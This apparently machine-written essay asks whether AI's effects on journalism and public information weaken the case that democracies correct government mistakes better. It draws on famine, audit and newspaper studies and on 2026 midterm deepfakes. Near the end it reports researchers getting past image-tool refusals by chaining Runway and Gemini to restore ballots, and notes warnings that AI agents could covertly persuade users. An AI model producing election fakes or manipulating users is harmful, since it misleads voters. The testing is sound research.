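# Whether AI damage to press and public information undercuts the case that democracies correct mistakes better

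## What is the argument that democracies correct mistakes better, and how could AI weaken it?

Political philosophers have long argued that democracies are better than autocracies at noticing and correcting mistakes in policy and government, because journalists can publish bad news about the government and voters can dismiss the people responsible. The argument has a new use in debates about artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China are racing to build AI systems that outperform human experts, and they will probably make serious mistakes on the way. If democracies find and correct their mistakes sooner, that is a reason to want democracies to lead. The objection is that AI may damage the press and public debate that make correction possible, through fabricated media, automated persuasion and reliance on a few AI companies for information.

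### The five steps of correction

Suppose a city's water department switches to a cheaper treatment that corrodes old pipes, and lead gets into the drinking water. Correction begins with detection, when a children's doctor finds lead in blood tests and suspects the taps. Publication comes next, when a local newspaper prints the results. Uptake follows if parents learn of the report and believe it despite the department's denials. The parents then put pressure on those responsible by crowding council meetings, suing the city and threatening to vote out the mayor. The last step is revision, when the city goes back to the old treatment and replaces the pipes.

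Because each step depends on the one before, one weak step can make the whole process fail. In an invented example, if each of the five steps has a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one has succeeded, the city corrects its mistake about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Halving only the chance of uptake lowers this to about 30 percent, even though the doctor, the newspaper and the courts work as well as before.

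Real societies protect themselves by having several ways to complete each step. A water inspector or a university chemist might have found the lead if the doctor had not. If three observers each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 87.5 percent. The added protection depends on their independence. If all three rely on the same faulty database, so that they either all notice the lead or all miss it, the chance falls back to 50 percent.

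The routes are information channels, meaning any path by which news of a mistake reaches citizens or citizens' views reach government. Both directions matter, because a council that cannot tell how many residents are angry may not fix the water, even if the newspaper has reported the problem well.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every government makes serious mistakes, and no government can tell in advance which of its decisions they are.
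2. A society that corrects a serious mistake early suffers less than one that corrects it late or never.
3. Correction requires all five steps. These in turn require people who are free to investigate, publish and object, and some means of removing rulers who refuse to change course.
4. Democracies meet these requirements better than autocracies do. The resulting difference in how well they correct serious mistakes is the correction advantage.
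5. Whoever leads the development of advanced AI will make serious mistakes in doing so, and the leader's own institutions will have to correct them.
6. Democracies will still have the correction advantage when those mistakes arise.
7. Therefore, other things being equal, democracies should lead the development of advanced AI.

Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, and premise 4 is a historical claim that can be tested against evidence. Premise 5 has a problem that is easy to miss. A newspaper can pay a laboratory to test tap water, but it cannot test an AI model that a private company has not released. A country might therefore have an excellent record of correcting its wars, taxes and water policies and still be slow to see what is going wrong inside its AI companies. Premise 6 is the one that AI's effect on public information threatens. It is easy to take for granted because it seems to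 follow from premise 4, but it follows only if nothing important changes in the meantime.

### Where the premises come from

The argument that fallible people need free discussion goes back at least to 1859, when the English philosopher John Stuart Mill published *On Liberty*. Mill thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, so he asked why human opinions and conduct are on the whole as reasonable as they are. His answer was that human errors are "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them through experience and discussion. They need discussion as well as experience because experience has to be interpreted and because facts have no effect on a mind until someone presents them. Mill concluded that we can rely on human judgment "only when the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand".

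That passage covers publication and uptake fairly closely. But Mill was worried about silencing, by governments or by an intolerant public, and the obvious remedy for that is to let more people speak. AI poses a different danger, because the doctor's report might go unnoticed among a thousand fabricated ones even if everyone in the city is free to speak.

The usual source for the later steps, pressure and revision, is Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher who published *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1945. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) complained that readers had missed the book's central theory. Philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule, but Popper wanted to ask how to design a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. In *Der Spiegel* (1987) he had even said that there are only two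 forms of state, those in which this is possible and those in which it is not. Popper did not claim that voters are wise, and wrote of majority votes: "We do not even say that it will usually be right." He saw election day as a "Day of Judgment", on which a government answers for what it did and failed to do.

Popper held that people who have lived through a party's time in power and "felt its repercussions" are at least partly qualified to judge it. Voters can feel high prices or a lost war without any newspaper, so some correction would survive even severe damage to the press. But if nobody feels a flaw in an AI system until it causes a disaster, voters depend entirely on someone telling them about it beforehand. Popper also insisted that responsibility must be clear. He opposed proportional representation largely because coalition partners share the blame and voters end up holding none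 of them responsible. Responsibility for an AI failure could be similarly unclear, because a company, its customers, a regulator and a legislature might all share it.

Popper's voters judge a government after the fact. Other theorists have asked how democracies combine what different citizens know, and Elizabeth Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) compares three models. In the Condorcet Jury Theorem, voters choose between a right and a wrong option. If each has a better than even chance of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem gives conditions under which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individual problem-solvers.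 Anderson prefers the model of the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought of policy as a kind of experiment. She thinks it represents the participants' differing knowledge, the interplay of voting with discussion, and feedback from periodic elections and protests better than the two theorems do.

Dewey's model is a theory of error correction because it includes feedback. The jury theorem describes a single vote and includes no way to discover afterwards that the majority chose badly. But it does show why voters' errors need to be independent. If voters all ask the same chatbot, their errors are no longer independent, and adding more voters does not help when the chatbot is wrong.

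The philosopher Robert Talisse has argued that Deweyan democracy is unacceptable as an ideal because reasonable people in a free society go on holding conflicting moral views, which John Rawls called reasonable pluralism. This objection also limits the argument from error correction, because citizens who disagree about what government is for will disagree about which policies are mistakes. The argument is strongest for harms that nearly everybody recognises, such as lead in the water.

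The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari applies the idea of self-correction to AI. Speaking about his book *Nexus* in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (2024), he described dictatorship and democracy as two ways for information to flow. In a dictatorship, all information goes to one centre, which makes all the decisions. In a democracy, much of it passes between companies, associations and individuals without going through the centre, and "self-correcting mechanisms" can identify and reverse the centre's mistakes. Elections are one such mechanism but are not enough on their own. Harari pointed to Russia and Venezuela, where rulers who had won elections would not give up power, and argued that a government that controls the courts and the media can easily manipulate election results.

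Harari is also much less hopeful than Mill about open discussion. He argued that truth takes a lot of work to establish and is usually complicated and often painful, while fiction is easy to produce and can be as simple and flattering as its author likes. Adding information therefore favours fiction, unless a society pays institutions such as universities, newspapers and courts to establish the truth. On this view, AI matters to democracy partly because it makes fiction even easier to produce. *Nexus* leaves the outcome open. According to Wink's (2025) notes on the book, Harari thinks one of the biggest questions about AI is whether it will "favor or undermine" these mechanisms.

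### Amodei's separate case for democratic leadership

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of democratic leadership in AI, but his reasons are mostly different from the argument that democracies correct mistakes better. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was mainly about AI's benefits for biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace and work. According to his later summary, it also raised the possibility that authoritarian governments might use AI to watch and repress their citizens in ways that would be extremely hard to undo.

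Amodei made the fuller case in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay considers "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. An autocrat with autonomous weapons, AI surveillance and AI propaganda would not face that limit. A country with such systems could also overpower countries without them, and an early lead might keep growing because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Amodei therefore wants democracies to withhold advanced chips from the Chinese Communist Party and to equip themselves with AI for defence.

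That reasoning would apply even to a democracy that was slow to notice its own mistakes, so long as it did not repress its people or conquer its neighbours. So most of Amodei's case would hold even if AI completely destroyed democracies' advantage in correcting mistakes.

The two arguments meet on the question of how to restrain a democratic government that has advanced AI. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who worry him. His reason is that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could get around the safeguards that keep armies and intelligence services from acting against their own population. He observes that "some of these safeguards are already gradually eroding in some democracies", and he proposes a hard line against domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. To enforce that line, someone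 has to notice when a government crosses it, tell the public and make the government stop, which are the same steps a democracy uses to correct other mistakes.

Amodei also worries about the public's ability to judge. In his view, a personal AI agent that got to know its user over years and used that knowledge to shape all of their opinions would be far more powerful than any propaganda on TikTok. He warns that companies in his own industry could "brainwash" their users. He sees the growing public backlash against AI as a possible corrective, but thinks it is currently misdirected because much of it concerns things he does not consider real problems, such as data centres' water use. Amodei has an obvious interest in which complaints about AI companies people take seriously, but he identifies an easily overlooked failure, in which citizens apply plenty of pressure to the wrong problem.

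### The undercutting objection

The undercutting objection is that AI removes the conditions on which democracies' advantage in correcting mistakes depends. Someone can accept premise 4, that democracies have corrected their mistakes better for two centuries, and still deny premise 6. The objection therefore differs from the older complaint that democracies never had this advantage because the press was always partisan and voters always inattentive. Past failures are evidence for that complaint, but the undercutting objection requires evidence that the conditions for correction have changed and that AI caused the change.

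It is really a collection of separate threats, which would strike at different steps.

| Threat | Step it would hit | How |
|---|---|---|
| Less original reporting, as AI answers draw readers and income away from publishers | Detection, publication | Fewer people look for mistakes or write about them |
| Media capture, in which a government or owner controls what news suppliers report through payment, pressure or ownership | Publication | If a few AI companies supply most news, there are fewer firms to control |
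| Synthetic media: images, audio, video or text that AI has produced, whether or not anyone means to deceive | Uptake | People believe false reports |
| The liar's dividend, which a guilty person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake | Uptake | People doubt true reports |
| Errors by an AI intermediary, meaning a chatbot, search summary or assistant that stands between a reader and the original source | Uptake | The report reaches people garbled or not at all |
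| Persuasion by chatbots, including stealth persuasion, where the operator has told the chatbot to push a view without saying so | Uptake, pressure | People excuse the mistake or blame someone else |
| AI swarms: many AI-run accounts, directed together, that pose as separate people | Pressure, revision | Officials cannot tell what real citizens want |

Four of the seven threats affect uptake, and fabricated video is perhaps the most familiar of them. The loss of reporting deserves at least as much attention, because later steps cannot make up for a failure of detection. If no one tests the water, residents have no report to believe or doubt. Such failures are also hard to study, because there is no record of mistakes that nobody has found.

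*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 paper by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues at universities and AI companies, offers a broader scheme with three kinds of effects. Epistemic effects bear on citizens' ability to make informed choices, material effects on how elections and government operate, and foundational effects on principles such as accountability and the balance of power. Most of the threats in the table are epistemic. Amodei's essay describes a foundational one that has little to do with information. He suggests that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population. If AI did most of the work, citizens might be well informed about a mistake but have much less leverage over the people who made it.

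Summerfield and colleagues also matched each class of harm with a class of benefit. AI can check facts, give voters balanced information, help opponents find common ground and help policymakers use data. An AI system that sorted through hospital records might have found the lead before the doctor did. The objection therefore depends on AI's net effect. Evidence that AI has harmed one channel does not establish net harm if AI has improved another channel that serves the same step.

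### Three versions of the objection

The claim that AI undermines democratic error correction could mean any of three things. To distinguish them, imagine a scale from 0 to 100 for how reliably a political system corrects serious mistakes. Nobody has such a measure, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose democracies start at 70 and autocracies at 40, and developing advanced AI safely requires 60.

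One claim is that AI could reduce democracies' ability to correct mistakes below the level safety requires. If AI takes 20 points from both systems, democracies drop from 70 to 50 and autocracies from 40 to 20. The gap is still 30 points, so premise 6 remains true and democracies remain the better choice to lead, but a democratic victory in the race would not make the outcome safe. Harari's gloomiest warning, quoted in GZERO Media's *AI is a “social weapon of mass destruction” to humanity*, is of this kind. He says AI could "destroy trust between people and destroy the ability to have a conversation". Anyone who accepts this claim has reason to want slower development or stronger institutions, whichever country is ahead.

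Another claim is that democracies lose their lead over autocracies. Suppose democracies slip only to 65 while autocracies, using AI to find out what is going wrong in their provinces, climb to 65. Both systems now clear the bar, and error correction gives no reason to prefer either, although Amodei's reasons are unaffected. Harari (2018) made an early form of this argument in an Atlantic essay, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. He wrote that democracies usually outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they processed information better, and that AI might cancel that advantage. By 2024 he was presenting this as one hypothesis among others, along with the reply that an AI at the centre of a dictatorship would still make mistakes and nobody could correct them. A reviewer of the book, in barcelona.cat's *Nexus*, also doubts the prediction, arguing that AI has no aims beyond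 those people give it and that governments have kept nuclear weapons under control for nearly eight decades. Testing the claim requires comparing democracies with autocracies, and studies of American or European voters cover only the democracies.

The remaining claim is that the damage arrives before democracies have used their advantage. They might well adapt to AI eventually, as readers learn what to distrust and legislators write new rules, and their score might fall to 45 and return to 70 within fifteen years. But that recovery would come too late if the decisions about advanced AI were made while the score was low. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though he allowed that it could be considerably further off. Many governments serve terms of four or five years. If the shorter estimate is right, an election, Popper's Day of Judgment,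 may come once in the critical period or not at all. Most of the correcting would then fall to institutions that can act between elections, chiefly reporters, courts and legislatures, and they would need reliable information just when AI was doing the most damage to its supply.

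## Do a free press and informed voters in fact correct government mistakes?

AI can only undercut democracies' advantage in correcting mistakes if they have one. Countries with a free press tend to have less corrupt governments, but this does not by itself prove that the press reduces corruption. Snyder and Strömberg point out in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2008) that corrupt governments have the strongest reasons to silence journalists, so bad government may cause a weak press. Similarly, people who care about politics both read more news and know more about their politicians. Researchers have therefore looked for places where the amount of news varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of government or citizens' interest in politics.

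### Famine and relief in India

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known claim in this field, that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. A government that acts early can usually prevent a famine by moving food into affected districts or paying people to work on public projects. Sen argued that newspapers report hunger early and that elections make it dangerous for a government to ignore those reports.

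India has had no major famine since it became independent in 1947. China, which had neither a free press nor competitive elections, had one between 1958 and 1961. Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, cite estimates that it killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people. India's history before independence also supports Sen. From 1880 the British administration had detailed Famine Codes, which set out the signs of a coming famine and the proper response, yet major famines followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. Officials therefore knew how to respond to famine long before they had to answer to voters. But independence changed much else in India besides the press and the vote, and neither comparing India with China nor comparing India before and after 1947 can separate these causes.

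Critics have also looked for counterexamples within democratic India. The government of Bihar declared a famine in 1967 after a severe drought, and scholars still disagree about how many people died and whether the relief effort succeeded. Dan Banik, in *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007), studied the district of Kalahandi in Orissa, where starvation deaths continued despite years of newspaper reports. Sen accepted part of this point. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Chronic malnutrition is less newsworthy than a sudden famine and embarrasses a government less. Sen's claim is therefore strongest for disasters that are visible, quick and fairly cheap to prevent.

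Besley and Burgess tested the mechanism behind Sen's claim by comparing India's sixteen major states with one another from 1958 to 1992. They asked whether a state government did more about a bad harvest or a flood when more of its people read newspapers. In simplified form, their equation was

relief = state effect + year effect + a × shock + b × newspapers + c × (shock × newspapers) + error.

The state effect absorbs everything about a state that stays the same over the period, such as its geography, and the year effect absorbs everything that affects all states at once, such as a national recession. The main coefficient, c, measures how much more strongly a government reacts to the same shock when newspaper circulation is higher. After a 10 percent fall in food production, a state with median circulation increased its public distribution of food by 1 percent, while a state at the 75th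 percentile increased it by 2.28 percent.

Besley and Burgess found that newspapers in regional languages accounted for the whole link between circulation and relief, while circulation in English and Hindi made no significant difference. Regional papers are the most likely to report a local flood and to reach the people it has hurt. The finding makes it less likely that circulation simply stands for education or prosperity, because it is hard to think of general social progress that would raise only regional papers' sales. The researchers also used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, since party-owned papers tend to sell fewer copies, and the link with relief remained. That test works only if ownership has no other connection to relief, which is open to doubt, because states where parties own many newspapers may differ politically in other ways. The study measured the food and money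 that governments handed out, but not how many lives this aid saved.

### What Brazilian voters did with audit reports

In Brazil, a lottery determined which voters learned about corruption before an election. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities at random and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days to examine how the mayor's administration had spent federal money. In São Francisco do Conde, they found the municipality had paid a firm R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The firm had given the mayor an apartment worth R$600,000. The federal government sent the audit reports to prosecutors and the municipal legislature, and released summaries to the media.

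Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared 205 municipalities audited before the October 2004 elections with 168 audited afterwards. All had first-term mayors who could run again. Because the lottery set the timing of the audits, the two groups were alike on average, including in how corrupt they were, but only voters in the first group could learn the findings before they voted.

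Where the audit came too late to inform voters, about 40 percent of mayors won re-election, almost regardless of how many corrupt acts the auditors later found. Without the reports, voters evidently could not tell honest mayors from dishonest ones. Where the report came out in time, about 53 percent of mayors with a clean record won, against about 20 percent of those with three violations. After adjusting for other differences, Ferraz and Finan estimated that publication lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points if the report listed two violations and by almost 14 points if it listed three. Local radio strengthened the effect in both directions. In a municipality with one station, a report of two violations lowered a mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean report in a place with local radio raised it by 17.

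These figures are less certain than the random design might suggest. The average effect of an early audit, a loss of 3.6 points, was too small to distinguish from chance, though a small average is expected if good reports help mayors and bad ones hurt them. The 7-point estimate excludes eleven municipalities with more than five violations and still passes only a lenient test of statistical significance. Across all 373 municipalities, a straight-line estimate is about half as large and could be due to chance, though a curved one shows a clear loss of 17.7 points at three violations. The lottery also did not decide which towns had radio stations. Even so, the overall pattern is good evidence that voters can use information about a particular official when someone provides it.

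### What politicians do when few reporters are watching

The Brazilian study concerns the punishment of past misconduct. A press that works well should also change how politicians behave in the first place. Researchers have tested this in the United States using differences in how closely congressional districts match newspaper markets. Newspapers sell in and around cities, while district boundaries follow population counts and party bargaining. Some districts therefore match a newspaper's market closely, while others contain only a small part of any paper's readership. Editors have little reason to write about a representative whom few of their readers can vote for.

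Snyder and Strömberg measured this with what they called congruence. For each newspaper sold in a county, they multiplied its share of the county's sales by the share of its readers who lived in the local congressional district, then added the results. In northwestern Missouri, 93 percent of the readers of the *St. Joseph News-Press* lived in the local district, against 18 percent of the readers of the *Kansas City Star*. If the *News-Press* had three quarters of a county's sales and the *Star* had the rest, congruence there would be (0.75 × 0.93) + (0.25 × 0.18), or about 0.74. A county that read only the *Star* would score 0.18. A typical newspaper ran about 50 more articles a year about a representative when all of its readers lived in the district than when none did.

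Voters in high-congruence areas were better at naming a House candidate, by about as much as people with some college education are better than people with only a grade-school education. To check whether these voters were simply more interested in politics, Snyder and Strömberg also looked at knowledge that congruence should not affect. Voters in high-congruence areas were no better at naming their senators or saying which party controlled the House. Snyder and Strömberg also followed counties whose congruence changed when legislators redrew district boundaries, and found an effect on knowledge of about the same size.

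Going from zero to full congruence raised a representative's appearances as a witness before congressional committees by 46 percent, or about one and a half more per two-year Congress. It also narrowed the gap between the voting records of Democrats and Republicans by about a quarter, and counties with full congruence received about 10 percent more federal money. Snyder and Strömberg concede that their evidence on representatives' behaviour is weaker than their evidence on voters' knowledge. When they looked only at changes caused by redistricting, the effect on spending fell to between 3 and 5 percent and became statistically marginal.

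The study establishes that coverage makes politicians more responsive to their constituents, but this helps to correct a mistake only when the constituents recognise it as one. A representative who wins more federal money for one district may be taking it from another that needs it more. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who got plenty of coverage because his district was highly congruent, lost his seat in 1994 after 42 years in Congress, partly because local papers had reported his support for a crime bill that banned assault weapons. Whether his defeat corrected a mistake depends on what one thinks of the ban.

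Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applied the same method to 49 American states from 2000 to 2022. Only 10 percent of people in a 2018 survey could name their state legislator. An increase in congruence of one standard deviation, the typical spread between districts, raised that share by 2.9 percentage points. Even in well-covered districts, the great majority could not name their legislator, but legislators with more coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and took positions closer to those of their district's median voter.

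Gao, Lee and Murphy (2018), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, studied 204 American counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015 and had no more than two left. They measured the interest that local governments paid on their bonds, on the theory that lenders charge more if they expect a government to waste money. Three years or more after a closure, the interest rate on new bonds was 0.055 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase was 0.106 percentage points for bonds that depend on the income from a particular project, where officials have more opportunity to misuse the money.

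The obvious alternative explanation is that a declining local economy hurts both the newspaper and the town's credit. Gao and colleagues tested it in three ways:

- **Neighbouring counties.** They paired each county with a neighbour of similar population that had its own newspaper, since a regional slump should affect both. The county that lost its paper still paid 7.3 basis points more.
- **Other newspapers.** Where several papers remained after a closure, borrowing costs did not rise significantly. Where few or none remained, they rose by 10.3 basis points.
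- **Craigslist.** This website for classified advertisements took income from newspapers as it spread from city to city, and its arrival raised the chance of a closure by about 10 percentage points. The closures that it caused raised interest rates by four to six basis points.

All three tests suggest that the loss of the newspaper was the cause, but the amounts are modest. An increase of 5.5 basis points adds about 1.5 percent to the interest on a typical bond, and an increase of 10 costs about $650,000 over the ten-year life of an average $65 million issue. Lenders may also have charged more because they knew less about a town's finances, even if officials behaved as before. Gao and colleagues found signs that both officials' behavior and lenders' information changed. County deficits rose by about $53 per resident and government wages took a larger share of all local wages, but bond prices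 also became more erratic, as one would expect if buyers had less information. In the published version, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) added that borrowing costs rose significantly only for uninsured bonds, which implies that lenders saw a greater risk of default.

Each of these studies except Sen's compares places within a single democracy. They are good evidence that more reporting helps a democracy watch its officials, but they do not measure how much better democracies do than autocracies. The famine record remains the most striking evidence on that question, despite its flaws.

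### Doubts about the voters

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that elections do much to correct mistakes, because voters punish leaders for events beyond their control. In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They found that voters also punished the party in power for droughts and floods. If people vote this way, a government gains little by avoiding mistakes, since it may lose the election anyway because of bad luck.

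The shark result has not held up well. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) examined fatal attacks throughout American history and found no consistent effect on presidential elections. They also showed that the New Jersey result depended on debatable choices about which places to compare. The broader worry is more serious, but the Brazilian audits partly address it. Mayors in the two groups were equally corrupt on average and had the same luck, and voters treated the corrupt ones differently once they had the reports. Those reports, however, linked a specific offence to a specific administration. Voters who know only that something has gone wrong are much more likely to blame the wrong people. This further supports Popper's demand that responsibility be clear.

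Another criticism is that democracy gives people good reasons to remain ignorant. López (2024), in *The More Democracy, the Better?*, uses public-choice theory, which applies economics to politics, to argue that democratic incentives make citizens ignorant and irrational and let them shift the burden of their decisions onto others. To illustrate the point about ignorance, suppose that the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and that one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of choosing correctly is then a tenth of a cent, too little to justify even a minute of reading. People have more reason to research a car before buying it, because their choice determines which car they get.

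This explains why so few Americans can name their state legislator. But it overlooks how little effort it takes to learn about politics when others do the work. Brazilian voters did not have to inspect their municipality's accounts, because auditors had done so and a radio presenter could read out the result. Voters' ignorance also varies with how well newspaper markets match district boundaries, which it would not do if it depended only on the small value of a single vote. López also compares democracy with free markets, which he thinks do more to keep a society open to criticism. An autocracy's subjects have even less reason to study policy than a democracy's voters do, so his argument could be correct and democracies could still correct mistakes better than autocracies.

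### Correction by a few attentive people

A defender of democracy can concede that most voters know little but reply that correction mostly depends on a few people whose job is to pay attention, such as reporters, auditors, judges and opposition politicians. Bell, a poor suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 residents, is an example. According to Gao and colleagues, residents had long wondered why their town officials lived so well. Bell's newspaper had shut down in the late 1990s, and a local activist said residents had tried in vain to interest the media. In July 2010 *Los Angeles Times* reporters examined the town's salaries and found that its manager, Robert Rizzo, was earning $787,637 a year. Two months later the district attorney charged eight officials, alleging they had stolen $5.5 million.

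The residents' suspicions had achieved nothing for years, but a few reporters and a prosecutor did in two months what thousands of voters had failed to do. Similarly, in Brazil, professional auditors detected corruption and opposition candidates did much of the publicising. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger spread the auditors' findings with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes. Ferraz and Finan also cite an experiment by Benjamin Olken in 608 Indonesian villages, where central government audits did more to control corruption in building projects than greater participation by the villagers did.

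The wider public still matters. Prosecutors could act against the Bell officials whatever voters thought, because the officials were accused of crimes, but many of the most damaging government mistakes are legal. No court could have convicted an Indian state government for sending too little food after a flood. Besley and Burgess found that, for a given harvest failure or flood, states responded more strongly where governments had more reason to fear losing votes, because turnout had been higher and party competition was closer. Attentive institutions can detect and publicize a lawful mistake, but unless they can overrule the government, they still need voters to press it to change course.

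The few people who pay attention can also all fail at once. Gao and colleagues cite a study of the chemical company DuPont, whose plant released a toxic chemical called C8. DuPont was by far the largest employer in the area, and the local press played down the story. A newspaper may be willing to investigate a mayor but much less willing to investigate a company the whole town depends on. Brazil's auditors had an advantage because they worked for the federal government and were investigating local mayors. Investigating the president would have been harder, and the most serious mistakes with advanced AI are likely to involve national governments and very large companies.

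### How much the public needs to know

The public may need to know almost nothing if a court or regulator can act alone. When correction depends on an election, voters need to know enough to put the government's majority at risk, but that can be very little. The mayors in the Brazilian study had won their previous elections by an average of 13 to 14 percentage points. A mayor with that lead loses if about 7 in every 100 voters switch to the runner-up.

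The model Besley and Burgess built to explain their results works in the same way. The votes a politician gains by helping flood victims depend on how many people are vulnerable to floods, how many of them vote and how many learn about the help. Suppose that 30 percent of citizens are vulnerable, 60 percent of them vote, and better reporting informs an extra 10 percent of those voters. The politician gains the votes of 1.8 percent of all citizens (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.10). That justifies a lot of effort in a close race but none in a safe seat, so how much the public must know for mistakes to be corrected depends on how competitive elections are.

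But the model treats uninformed people as harmless. Besley and Burgess assume that vulnerable citizens who have not heard about the government's efforts do not vote, and note that the results would be the same if they voted at random. Votes based on a shared false belief do not cancel out as random votes tend to, which is why the jury theorem needs independent errors. If reporting moves 1.8 percent of citizens towards a politician who deserves support and a false story moves 2 percent the other way, the politician loses support overall, even though nearly everyone else is as well informed as before.

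Democracies have therefore corrected some serious mistakes even though most people cannot name their legislators, and AI would do little harm merely by keeping people that ignorant. But it could do great harm by giving the same false belief to the few percent of voters who decide a close election, or by leaving more towns in Bell's position, where residents suspect something is wrong but have no reporter to find out what.

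## Do fabricated images, recordings and articles mislead people, or make them doubt true reports?

Synthetic media can lead people to believe a false report or disbelieve a true one. In the city with lead in its water, a prankster might circulate a fake laboratory report about a chemical that is not there, or the water department might dismiss the doctor's genuine blood tests as AI forgeries.

Disbelief in true reports generally damages error correction more than belief in false ones. The fake laboratory report would cause a needless alarm, which the city could end by testing the water. If parents wrongly dismiss the blood tests, they have no reason to ask for more, and their children keep drinking lead. Doubt is also easier to produce than false belief. A forger needs a new fake for every subject, while an official can use the same denial against any document or recording. False reports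 do the most harm when nobody has time to check them. A forged recording that appears two days before a close election could decide the result before anyone corrects it.

### Synthetic media in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more synthetic media in the November 2026 midterm elections than they had two years earlier. The best counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads and looks for those that sponsors have made or enhanced with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 such ads by May, with about $20 million spent on them, and at least 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million. The October count was 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), an article from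 China's state news agency, Xinhua.

Republican candidates and groups supporting them sponsored 80 percent of the ads in the September count. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reported that 48 percent of the ads carried a disclaimer about AI in May. By September, the share had fallen to 31 percent.

Some of the ads make a real candidate appear to say things he or she did not say. In Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity showed a lifelike James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate, saying that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact said it was one of six AI ads the group posted to mock him. Xinhua reported that another ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

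The Wesleyan researchers relied on news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they missed some ads. But their total includes both ads with fabricated speeches and ads that merely contain AI visuals, which may deceive nobody. And $137 million is a small part of what campaigns spent. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) puts advertising in Senate races alone at nearly $500 million for less than three weeks of September.

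Anyone with a chatbot could make similar material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular AI tools that researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. When the researchers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, all six consistently declined to endorse them, though they made small factual errors. Claude, for instance, correctly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

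The same companies' safeguards were much weaker for pictures and sound. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing false content, including a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. When the researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then gave that image to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back.

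In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported on a new round of tests in October and found that, of the companies behind six image generators, only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. Its ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had already reported in 2024, in *Fake Image Factories*, that leading image tools created election disinformation in 41 percent of its tests.

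A fabricated article, unlike a fabricated advertisement, can borrow the reputation of a real newspaper. In October 2026, according to Ahmed, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent journalists and write their copy. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy seemed so authentic that legitimate outlets were publishing it. Trusting only established outlets does not protect readers from such stories, because the forgers have deceived the editors.

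### How many people believe the fakes?

Counting fakes doesn't show how many people they mislead or lead to doubt true reports. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). An appearance may have ten viewers or ten million, and AI may not have produced every claim. Even a reliable number of viewers would not show how many believed a fake or changed their vote because of it. If a million people see a fabricated ad, 20 percent of them take it for real, and 5 percent of those change their vote because of it, the ad changes 10,000 votes. If only 2 percent take it for real, it changes 1,000, but a count of fakes would include one ad in both cases.

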